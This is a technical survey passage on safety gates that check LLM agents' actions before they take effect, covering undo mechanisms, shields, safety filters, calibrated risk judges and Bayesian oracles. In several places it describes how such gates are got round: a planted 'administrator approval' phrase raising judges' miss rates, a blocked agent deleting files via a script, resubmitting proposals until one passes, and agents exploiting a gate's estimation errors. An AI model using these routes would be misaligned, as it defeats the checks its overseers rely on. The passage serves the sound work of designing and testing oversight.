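An undo mechanism lets an action take effect before the user decides whether to keep it. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check code before it runs. They built a system that executed an LLM's actions and let the user reverse them. For databases, it offered two methods. One kept the transaction open until the user accepted or rejected the result, which guaranteed a clean reversal but could make other users wait. The other asked the LLM to write a reverse operation, which the system tested on a stripped-down copy of the database that the LLM had also written. This avoided the waiting but did not guarantee a clean reversal.

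GoEX kept a table of known reversals for calls to web services. If a call was not in the table, the LLM proposed a reversal, and the system recorded whether it worked. The designers aimed to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". One mistake is acceptable for a chat message but could be very expensive for a bank transfer. If an action could not be undone, Patil and colleagues instead limited the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

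Many agent systems use an older method, the Saga pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to work by Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and if the task fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Compensation can make up for an effect without erasing it, as in Gray's example of the underpaid employee. Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with no leftover effects. A method that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work finished 16 (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their version of Saga compensation and the other alternatives each finished between 0% and 7%.

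No form of undo works on what outsiders have already seen. In Atomix, the hotel and anyone else who checks its availability can see the reservation before the task commits. If the agent briefly holds the last room, another traveler may book elsewhere, and canceling the reservation does not bring that traveler back. The cleanup agent could move the directory to a trash folder for 30 days instead of deleting it. The files would be safe, but if a nightly job failed without them, someone might make a decision the next morning from an incomplete report. Staging avoids this by keeping the effect hidden, but then the agent can't get a response from outside, so an agent that needs the other team's reply has to send its question for real.

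### Shields

Ray's assumption that a refusal is harmless fails when the environment can cause harm by itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading toward a cliff. If the gate waits until a command would take the car over the edge, it acts too late. It has to slow the car while there is still room to stop.

The shield was designed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Before training starts, an algorithm builds the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows and the agent responds. The algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid breaking the rule forever, however the environment moves. The shield then permits an action only if that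 action is certain to lead to one of these states. It can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

The main example is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second, and between 0 and 1 liter per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Opening it at 94 liters could bring the level to 100, which the rule forbids, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow add 6 liters and the valve cannot close sooner. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 liters, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 liters.

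Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with both the model and the history. But that environment may not be the real one. If the inflow never actually exceeds 1 liter per second, opening the valve at 94 liters would be safe, but the shield still forbids it.

An optimistic model has worse consequences. If the inflow can actually reach 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters can bring the level to 102, and the tank overflows. The proof does not cover this case because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. When the algorithm solves the game, it therefore counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent.

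*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this work for small grid worlds. The software generates the model directly from the simulated environment, so the model can match that environment exactly, whereas someone has to measure or guess how a real tank or server behaves. The shield can also plan for an opponent's worst moves.

### Keeping a way back

A shield of this kind has to be worked out in advance for every state, which becomes impractical when there are many states. A gate can instead check, before each action, that the system will still be able to return to safety afterwards. The Simplex architecture in control engineering uses this idea. A complex controller runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simpler, well-tested backup before the system leaves the region from which the backup can recover.

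Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed a version that computes the way back as it goes, which they call a predictive safety filter. It requires a model *f* of the system, limits on the states and inputs, and a small set *S* of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. When the learned controller proposes an input *u*, the filter looks for a sequence of *n* inputs *v*₀, …, *v*ₙ₋₁ that minimizes

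‖*v*₀ − *u*‖

subject to

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ), with every state and input within its limits and *x*ₙ in *S*.

Here *x*₀ is the current state. The plan ends in a safe state, and its first input, *v*₀, is as close as possible to the proposed input, *u*. If *u* can begin such a plan, the filter applies it unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest input that can. The filter applies only the first input of each plan, then plans again from the new state with a new proposal.

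Sometimes the filter finds no new plan of *n* steps. The previous plan still has *n* − 1 inputs left, and if the model is correct, the system is now exactly where that plan predicted, so those inputs still keep it within the limits and bring it to *S*. The filter then looks for a plan of *n* − 1 steps, and it is certain to find one because the rest of the old plan qualifies. If it again finds no full-length plan at the next step, it shortens the plan once more. In the worst case the system reaches *S*, where the known controller takes over. The filter always has a plan to fall back on because it found one before it allowed the last action. This argument requires a valid plan at the first step.

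For example, a car is traveling at 20 m/s toward an obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s², and *S* consists of standing still. Every half second, the filter either lets the car hold its speed or makes it brake fully. Holding speed for 0.5 s covers 10 m, and stopping afterward takes *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/10 = 40 m. The filter should therefore let the car hold its speed only if at least 50 m is clear.

Suppose the obstacle is 55 m ahead. The filter finds the plan "hold speed for half a second, then brake", stores it, and lets the car continue. Half a second later, 45 m is left. Holding speed for another half second and then braking would take 50 m, so the filter finds no new plan that starts by holding speed. It follows the rest of the stored plan and brakes, and the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle.

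On a wet road the brakes might provide only 4 m/s². Stopping then takes 400/8 = 50 m, and holding speed first raises that to 60 m. A filter still set for 5 m/s² would let the car continue with 55 m left. It would brake as planned with 45 m left, but the stored plan relied on stronger braking than the car had, so the car would hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. A filter set for 4 m/s² would have braked with 55 m left and stopped the car in time.

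| Weakest braking that the filter allows for | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Clear road needed to hold speed for 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 50 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 60 m |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 110 m |

The 10 m difference between the first two rows is extra distance required by model uncertainty. Even if the brakes can in fact deliver 5 m/s², the cautious filter prevents the car from holding its speed anywhere between 50 and 60 m from the obstacle. A recent measurement of the brakes on the same road could eliminate that extra distance. If the braking could be as weak as 2 m/s², the extra distance would grow to 60 m, and the car might hardly be able to drive at that speed in heavy traffic.

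Wabersich and Zeilinger build this margin into the filter by tightening its limits. They assume that the model's prediction error at each step is bounded. Errors accumulate over a plan, so the limits get stricter with each step, but by less each time because the controller can correct part of each error. They prove that, for any amount of tightening, the system stays safe with a chosen probability if the model's error is small enough and the filter has a valid plan at the start.

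They tested the filter in a simulation where a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright, at 180°, without going past 185°. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in all, without passing the limit. The same learning method broke the limit when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The test shows that the method can work on a simple system, but the safety margin was large. Each 20-step plan had to end with the pendulum nearly at rest and, before the margin was applied, within 30° of hanging straight down. By the paper's formula, the margin reduced that to about 19°.

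If the model's error exceeds the assumed bound, the guarantee no longer holds. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution, because it penalizes exceeding the system's limits instead of forbidding it. This calculation steers the system back to states where the original filter works. It helps if the system can survive a brief violation, but not if the violation is a collision.

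The choice of *S* can also be wrong. Standing still is safe in a parking lot but not on a railway crossing. For the cleanup agent, a safe end state might be the directory restored from backup. A gate could require a fresh backup and a successful test restore before it releases the deletion, and it could block any further deletion that would make restoring impossible. Once an email has reached the wrong person, there is no safe state to return to, so all the protection has to come before it is sent.

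## What a gate can promise when its checks can be wrong

A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers by adding up the amounts. Ray's payment assistant also has a rule against emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list, and arithmetic can't determine whether a message contains personal information. For that, the gate needs a judge, such as an LLM or a trained classifier, to give each proposed action a risk score. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Because the judge will sometimes be wrong, the gate can guarantee at most a low error rate. The guarantee must state what the rate is a percentage of, because 1% of all proposals, 1% of harmful proposals and 1% of committed actions can be very different numbers.

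### Misses against false blocks

A lower threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Suppose the cleanup agent can see only when someone last wrote to a directory, and past cases show the following pattern:

| Last write | Directories in use | Unused directories | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Within a month, but not a day | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| More than a month ago | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

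The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, or how many times as common a reading is among directories in use as among unused ones. A gate that protects only directories with a write in the last day misses 40% of those in use and wrongly blocks 1% of unused ones. If it protects every directory with a write in the last month, both error rates are 10%. To reduce misses to 5%, it would also have to block half of the directories with no write in the last month, chosen at random because their readings are the same. Its false-block rate would then be 55%.

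Ray's Theorem 2 proves that, for any permitted miss rate, a gate gets the fewest false blocks possible with its information by blocking the readings with the highest likelihood ratio first, choosing at random within the last group if necessary. The proof uses a 1933 result of Neyman and Pearson. If a rule blocks a reading with a low ratio while allowing one with a high ratio, shifting some of its blocking from the first to the second catches more harmful actions with no more false blocks. Combining several judges or adding another layer of software cannot improve on this limit if they all work from the same information.

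Better information can make a gate's checks more accurate. For example, a log of reads might show which untouched directories a program still uses. More information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a real judge may use it badly. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls that differed only in who had given the instruction, a trusted user or an untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the call could pick out the unauthorized one at most 50% of the time. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters got 96.7% right, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion got 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

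### Rare harms and repeated commits

Suppose 50 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable ones. The gate stops 45 harmful actions and releases 5. It also stops about 498 of the 9,950 acceptable actions, so only about 8% of its blocks are justified. A person who reviews the blocks may start approving the blocked actions without looking, because most are false alarms. For half of the blocks to be justified, the judge would have to reduce its false-block rate from 5% to about 0.45% and still catch as many harmful actions.

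Accuracy is a poor measure of such a judge. This one is right about 95% of the time, but a gate that released everything would be right 99.5% of the time. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that predict whether an agent's actions will turn out to be risky could have fairly high accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases.

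Comparisons between judges can also be distorted when the share of harmful cases differs between their tests. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that operate phones and compares it with other methods on a public benchmark. CORA's alarms were correct 58.65% of the time, against 14.29% for a general-purpose model acting as a critic. But the published error rates imply that about half of the cases were risky in CORA's test and only about 5% in the critic's. CORA caught 76% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 54% of safe ones. At those rates, only about 7.5% of its alarms would have been correct on the critic's mix of cases.

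Small risks add up when an agent commits many actions. If each commit has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful commit in 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Ray gives the general formula for *H* proposals, a share *q* of which are harmful, and a gate that misses a share *m* of the harmful ones:

1 − (1 − *qm*)ᴴ.

For the judge above, *qm* is 0.05%, which gives a risk of about 2.5% over 50 proposals and 39% over 1,000. To keep the total risk over 50 commits to 5%, a designer can limit each commit's risk to 0.1%. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. But errors that share a cause tend to occur together, so most tasks go well and a few contain many harmful commits.

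### When blocking changes what comes next

An easy way to evaluate a gate is to run its judge on the logged actions of an agent that had no gate. This can be misleading because blocking an action may change what the agent proposes next. If a gate blocks a delete command, one cleanup agent might give up, while another might write a script that deletes the same files. Their logs from runs without a gate could be identical, because neither agent would have needed the script.

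Ray proves the point with two systems that each propose two actions. The judge gives every action the same score, so it provides no information. If the gate allows the first action, the second is harmless in both systems. If the gate blocks the first action, the second is still harmless in system A but harmful with probability *p* in system B. A gate that must never release a harmful action has to block the first action in both systems. It can then allow the second in A but must block it in B, where a share 1 − *p* of these second blocks are false. The ungated logs and the judge's scores are the same for both systems, so the designer cannot use them to tell the systems apart and has to observe how the agent responds to being blocked.

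A gate may also need to keep a record of the actions it has blocked. In another of Ray's models, a blocked agent gets one retry, and the judge gives every retry the same score. The retry is harmful 60% of the time if the blocked action had a high risk score, and 2% of the time if it had a low one. A gate that stores the first score can treat the two cases differently. When the chance of a harmful action is limited to 5% per task, the best such gate blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable actions per task. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best single threshold blocks 1.14.

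Ray also ran a real LLM agent 949 times with and without a gate on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack the agent. Attacks succeeded 45 times without a gate and 4 times with a gate based on the 3-billion-parameter model. That gate blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes these 5 as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next, but some could be due to chance if the agent does not behave identically on every run.

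### Conformal calibration

A risk score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, since one judge may give it to most harmful actions and another to hardly any. Conformal calibration uses past cases with known answers to choose a threshold with a known error rate. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades. The method works with any score, good or bad. Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order, like cards from a shuffled deck.

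Suppose reviewers have collected 99 harmful actions and the judge has scored each one. If a new harmful action is exchangeable with them, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The designer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 old scores, and the gate blocks everything at or above it. The gate misses the new action only if its score is among the five lowest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%. For *n* harmful examples and a target miss rate *m*, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)*m* rounded down.

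The guarantee covers only misses. If the judge gives similar scores to harmful and acceptable actions, the threshold will be so low that the gate blocks most of both. With too few examples, the gate must block everything. For 17 examples and a 5% target, (17 + 1) × 0.05 is less than 1, so no score is low enough to serve as the threshold. Ray had this problem with 23 judges and 35 harmful examples, half of which were available for calibration at a time. At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. At 10%, the gate based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the harmful items and wrongly blocked 78% of the acceptable ones.

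To limit the risk over 50 commits to 5% by giving each commit a 0.1% target, a designer needs at least 999 harmful examples. The designer can instead calibrate on whole tasks, counting a task as a failure if the gate releases any harmful action in it. The 5% target then applies to the whole task, and 19 past tasks can be enough. But these tasks have to be representative from beginning to end, including how the agent reacts to being blocked.

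The promised miss rate is also an average over all harmful actions. If a tenth of those actions are payments and the rest are file deletions, a gate with a 5% miss rate could be missing 32% of the harmful payments and 2% of the harmful deletions. *A Gentle Introduction* reports a proof that, for an arbitrary continuous distribution, no method can guarantee the rate for every individual kind of case. Designers can calibrate separately for a few broad categories, such as payments and deletions, but each category then needs its own examples.

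An attacker can deliberately break exchangeability. Ray added a short phrase about administrator approval to the text the judges read. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. If a designer could prove that no attack raises the miss rate by more than η at any step, the risk over *H* steps would be at most the original target plus *H*η. Ray's tests do not provide such a limit, because a stronger attack may exist.

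An agent can also break exchangeability by learning from its own results. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that the agent's policy then depends on past data and also determines what data it collects next, so the standard guarantees do not directly apply. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from a policy known to be safe. They limit how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to choose any given action, and they calibrate this limit with data from the safe policy. They prove that this can keep expected loss within a chosen tolerance, but the designer must know both policies' action probabilities, and the environment must respond to actions as it did before.

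Feng and colleagues calibrated their phone gate on all proposed actions, acceptable ones included. They choose the highest threshold τ for which

(harmful calibration actions released at τ + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where the gate releases any action that scores τ or less. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful and gets through. Under exchangeability, at most a share α of all proposals will then be both harmful and released, on average. This promise can be very weak. In the example with 50 harmful actions in 10,000, a gate that released everything would meet a 1% target. Feng and colleagues describe such a target as a limit on the harmful share of the actions that the agent carries out, but their formula divides by all proposals. If the gate releases 100 of 1,000 proposals and 10 of them are harmful, it meets the target although 10% of the released actions are harmful.

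On the CORA paper's own set of 150 harmful phone tasks, the harm rate was 4.37% with CORA and 3.58% with AutoGLM, a phone agent without a gate. Both rates are below the 5% target used in CORA's calibration tests, so that target would not distinguish the two. CORA was much better at recognizing when to intervene, and on 150 harmless tasks it intervened wrongly in only 0.42% of cases. The test is therefore stronger evidence for CORA's judge than for its statistical guarantee.

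### SafeCommit and the set of plausible worlds

The gate in *SafeCommit*, an August 2026 preprint by Akewar and Ranjan, keeps a set of plausible worlds rather than a single risk score. Each world is one possible version of the facts that affect safety, such as whether a remembered file path still leads to the same place. A single score does not show which fact the agent is unsure about or what it should check next.

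In their example, an agent has to delete temporary files and send a note when it has finished. Its memory contains a directory listed as disposable and an approved recipient for the note. The directory holds recent files, and nothing recent confirms the recipient. The gate considers three worlds:

- The memory is correct, so both the deletion and the email are safe.
- The directory now holds shared results, so the deletion is unsafe but the email is safe.
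- Someone has replaced the recipient or planted a false record, so the email is unsafe.

An agent that acted on the most likely world might take both actions. SafeCommit commits an action only if it is safe in every world remaining in the set. Here it would hold both, since each is unsafe in at least one of those worlds.

To build the set, the system proposes candidate worlds from the agent's memory, observations, tool results and permissions, possibly with an LLM's help. It removes worlds that contradict firm evidence and scores the others by how poorly they fit the rest, for instance if they rely on an old record or conflict with a tool result. It keeps worlds that score at or below a threshold set by conformal calibration on past cases where the true world is known. With *n* such cases, the threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest of the true worlds' scores. For 2,000 cases and α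 = 0.05, this is the 1,901st. If the cases are exchangeable and the true world is among the candidates, it stays in the set with a probability of at least 95%. When *n* is too small for that rank to exist, the formula in the paper uses the highest score, which weakens the guarantee. With ten cases, the guarantee would be only 10/11, or about 91%.

Let *W* be the set of worlds that remain when the gate commits an action *a*. The action is safe in every world in *W*, so it is safe in reality if *W* contains the true world. An unsafe commit can therefore happen only when *W* lacks the true world, and the probability of that is at most α.

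When no action passes, SafeCommit looks for a probe. For each action, it finds the worlds in which the action would be unsafe and estimates how much of this blocking set each probe would remove. Its score for a probe *p* is

maxₐ E[reduction in the blocking set of *a*]/cost(*p*),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, checking the directory's owner and whether the path is a link can rule out the world with shared results. Looking up the recipient can rule out the world with the wrong address. Asking the user "are you sure?" may settle neither. After the probes, the agent might send the email and move the files to a temporary location instead of deleting them. If no probe scores high enough or the budget runs out, the agent waits, asks someone with authority, or does not act.

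The proof requires the set to contain the true world at the commit, after all the probes have run. A probe that is always correct cannot break this requirement, because it removes only false worlds. A probe that makes errors could remove the true world and leave nothing to block an unsafe action.

The true world may also have been missing from the start. If β is the chance that the system never proposed it, the probability of an unsafe commit is at most

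β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

This can happen in the three-world example because none of its worlds has both a shared directory and a wrong recipient. Suppose the directory is still temporary in the third world. When a probe finds that the directory is shared, only the second world remains, and the email is safe there. The gate then releases the email, although it may go to the wrong person.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with stale, conflicting and planted memories and with permissions that had changed. Each episode had three possible actions and between three and six worlds, and every probe gave a correct yes-or-no answer. They ran the test ten times, each with 2,000 episodes for calibration and 4,000 for evaluation. With α = 0.05 and at most two probes per episode, the results were:

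| Method | Unsafe commits | Task success | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Make at most one random probe, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Even a random probe reduced unsafe commits to 4.8%, which accounts for most of SafeCommit's improvement over acting on the most likely world. SafeCommit roughly halved that rate. Compared with a random probe, it helped most with conflicting records, where unsafe commits fell from 8.2% to 1.2%. With planted memories, they fell only from 4.8% to 3.9%.

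Without probes, the gate avoided harm mainly by blocking actions. The 2.5% unsafe rate is a share of all episodes, but the agent committed an action in only 47.2% of them, so about 5.3% of its commits were unsafe. This is consistent with the proof, which limits unsafe commits as a share of all decisions, but a user who expected at most 5% of committed actions to be unsafe would be wrong.

Akewar and Ranjan did not test any language-model agent. In the main test, the true world was always among the proposed ones, so β was zero. In a further test, they left the true world out of the proposed ones in about 10% of episodes, and unsafe commits rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. This is below the formula's limit of 15.1%, but it means that roughly three out of four omissions led to an unsafe commit. The agent never fell back in this test, so nothing in its behavior indicated that a world was missing. Better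 calibration can't help, because it only affects which proposed worlds are kept.

β would be hard to estimate, since people would have to check past cases for possibilities that the system failed to consider. The bound also assumes that the system correctly labels each action as safe or unsafe in each world. If it wrongly marks the deletion of shared results as safe, the gate will release the deletion even if the true world is in the set. The bound applies to only one commit at a time, so Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the commits in a long task.

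### The most cautious plausible theory

Calibration needs past cases that resemble the new one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a method that starts instead with a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, which the system updates as it observes more. They compare the theories to a committee of equally credible experts, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. If the gate uses the highest risk that any expert predicts, it never underestimates the risk, because that figure is at least as high as the one predicted by the expert who is right.

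A long list of theories would nearly always include one that predicts disaster, so Bengio and colleagues leave out the least plausible. They rank the theories by their current probability and keep a theory if it has at least a share *c* of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The gate then relies on the inequality

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ maxᵢ P(harm | action, theory *i*),

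where *i* ranges over the theories it has kept. It blocks the action if the right-hand side is above a chosen limit.

Suppose the cleanup agent has three theories about the delete command:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes only the directory's own files | 90% | 0.1% |
| It also deletes linked files on the same disk | 8% | 0.5% |
| It follows every link | 2% | 30% |

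The average risk is 0.73%, below the cleanup agent's threshold of 0.99%. With *c* = 0.05, the gate drops the theory that the command follows every link, and the highest remaining risk is 0.5%, so it allows the deletion. With *c* = 0.01, it keeps that theory and blocks the deletion because of the 30% risk. If the command does follow every link, only the gate with the lower cutoff has made the right decision.

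Bengio and colleagues prove that if *c* is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds at every step. This works because evidence rarely counts heavily against a true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's current probability never falls below δ times its prior, which keeps it above the cutoff. The proof does not need exchangeable data, so it still applies when the agent's own choices determine what it observes. It does require the true theory to have a prior above zero, so it does not cover a world that the designers left off the list.

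Nobody knows the true theory's prior in advance, so the designer has to guess how small *c* must be. If the prior is 2% and the inequality should hold with 95% probability, *c* must be below 0.001. The gate then has to consider every theory with a current probability of at least 0.1%, and a single theory that predicts harm is enough to block an action. Some theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data, so more data doesn't necessarily remove these false blocks. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit them.

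The gate was tested in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten options, each with an uncertain reward, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The agent started with 1,024 possible theories of the rewards and could make up to 25 choices. In 10,000 games per setting, a gate with a very low risk cutoff rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. A cutoff close to 1 led to frequent explosions. In between, the gate performed much like one that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a gate given the true theory had many explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. At exactly 10% per choice, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices is about 93%.

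With only 1,024 descriptions, a computer can update every probability exactly. A realistic set of theories would be far too large for that, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the probabilities and find the most cautious plausible theory. The proof does not cover errors in those estimates. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find such errors, and the gate would then approve harmful actions because its risk estimates were too low.

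## How errors in a world model grow during simulation

An agent that plans with a learned world model can exploit the model's errors even if it never learned to look for them. It simulates many steps ahead and picks the plan that looks best, and both of these make small errors larger.

### Small errors over many steps

An early mistake in a rollout affects every prediction after it. Suppose the cleanup agent simulates a planned job of 20 commands before running any of them. If the world model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the whole rollout has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of being right. By the 14th step, the rollout is more likely than not to contain an error. To be 90% sure of all 20 steps, the agent would need a model that gets each step right about 99.5% of the time.

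Real errors are often not independent. After one wrong prediction, the model continues from a state that may never occur on the real server, where it is likely to make more mistakes. If the errors instead cluster in a few kinds of task, more than 36% of rollouts will be entirely right. Some errors also don't affect the decision. For example, a rollout that gets a file's timestamp wrong may still show correctly whether a deletion destroys live data.

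The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, therefore deals with errors in the predicted value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

|*V*(*s*) − *V̂*(*s*)| ≤ εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεₚ/(2(1 − γ)²).

*V*(*s*) is the total reward a policy earns on average in the real world from state *s*, and *V̂*(*s*) is the total the model predicts for the same policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is less than 1. The model's reward predictions are off by at most εᵣ. Lobel and Parr measure transition errors with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. In every state, this sum is at most εₚ. The sum can be at most 2, so εₚ/2 is the largest share of probability that the model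 puts on the wrong next states. Some papers limit this share directly, under the name total variation distance, which removes the 2 from the formula.

The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon and is also the largest total discounted reward any policy can get. A wrong reward prediction affects only its own step, so the first term contains the horizon once. A wrong transition can put the simulation in the wrong state, and every later prediction may then be wrong, adding an error of up to 1/(1 − γ). This can happen at each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the second term contains the horizon squared.

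With correct rewards, the lemma gives these limits on the error in value:

| Effective horizon (and highest possible value) | Probability misplaced at each step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 50 | 33 |
| 100 | 5% | 495 | 83 |

An error of 495 is impossible when no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 5% of the total probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead. After *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − εₚ/2)ᵗ, which for 5% and 20 steps is again 36%. Their bound is

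1/(1 − γ) − (1 − εᵣ)/(1 − γ(1 − εₚ/2)),

and they prove that no smaller one holds in general. When the errors are very small, the two bounds nearly agree, so the growth with the square of the horizon is real.

In the example that reaches this bound, the world has two states, and the agent can never leave the one it starts in. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives none. The model wrongly includes a small chance of moving from the first state to the second. A model that omits a real chance of such a move can have an equally large error. For the cleanup agent, that omission is the dangerous mistake because the move is irreversible.

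The lemma compares how the same policy performs in the model and in the world. If the agent adopts the policy that performs best in its model, it can fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice the lemma's bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one. The limit εₚ also has to hold in every state, including states without any data.

### Short rollouts and replanning

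An agent can limit compounding errors by simulating only a few steps at a time. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained policies on many short rollouts, each starting from a state the agent had actually visited. They derived a bound on how far a policy's real return could fall below its return in rollouts with *k* simulated steps. Taken literally, the bound was best at *k* = 0, which would mean not using the model. They then measured how the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data. With a realistic growth rate in the bound, some simulation was worthwhile if the model was accurate enough. Their method needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually matched the performance of the best methods that used no model.

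Another remedy is model-predictive control, which means replanning after every real step, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety filter does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) presents PETS, a method that searches again after each step for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as one leading model-free method and 1/125 as much as another.

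In the 20-command job, an agent that observes the server after each command has a 95% chance of correctly predicting the next command's result, however many it has already run. It should still expect about one wrong prediction in the whole job, but it will notice the error and can adjust, unless the error was about the deletion. The agent should therefore run the reversible commands first, then simulate the deletion from the state it observes.

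Short rollouts can miss delayed harm. If a monthly report reads the directory, a one-day simulation will show no damage. The agent then needs a longer rollout or some other estimate of what happens later.

Designers can also train the model to cope with its own mistakes. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a world model for a four-legged robot and compared two ways of training it. One version learned to predict each next step from real recorded states, and the other learned from rollouts of its own predictions. Singh tested both on ten recorded episodes, holding out each in turn. After 368 simulated steps, or about seven seconds of motion, the first version's error was 5.9 times as large as the second's, and the second was better on all ten episodes. At a single step, the first version was slightly better on average, but only on six of the ten episodes.

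### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Errors also matter when an agent simulates only one step, because it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the simulated value of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, so the agent that chooses that action expects 1.54 on average and gets 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. The overestimate grows with the number of actions, averaging 0.85 with three, about 2 with 30 and about 2.5 with 100.

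The curse is weaker when the actions' true values are further apart. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and the same noise as above. When neighboring options differ by 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the result falls short of the estimate by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave only 0.22). When they differ by 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

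Because of this effect, a gate that relies on simulated values can release many bad actions. Suppose every plan the agent considers has a true value of −1, and the gate releases any plan with a simulated value above 0. With the same noise, a single plan has a 16% chance of passing. If the agent simulates ten plans and submits the one with the highest simulated value, the chance rises to 82%. Revising a blocked proposal until one version passes raises the chance in the same way.

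Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what such actions are usually worth. If the true values of similar actions have mean *m* and variance τ², and the simulation error has variance σ², both normally distributed, the adjusted value of an estimate *V* is

*m* + (*V* − *m*) τ²/(τ² + σ²).

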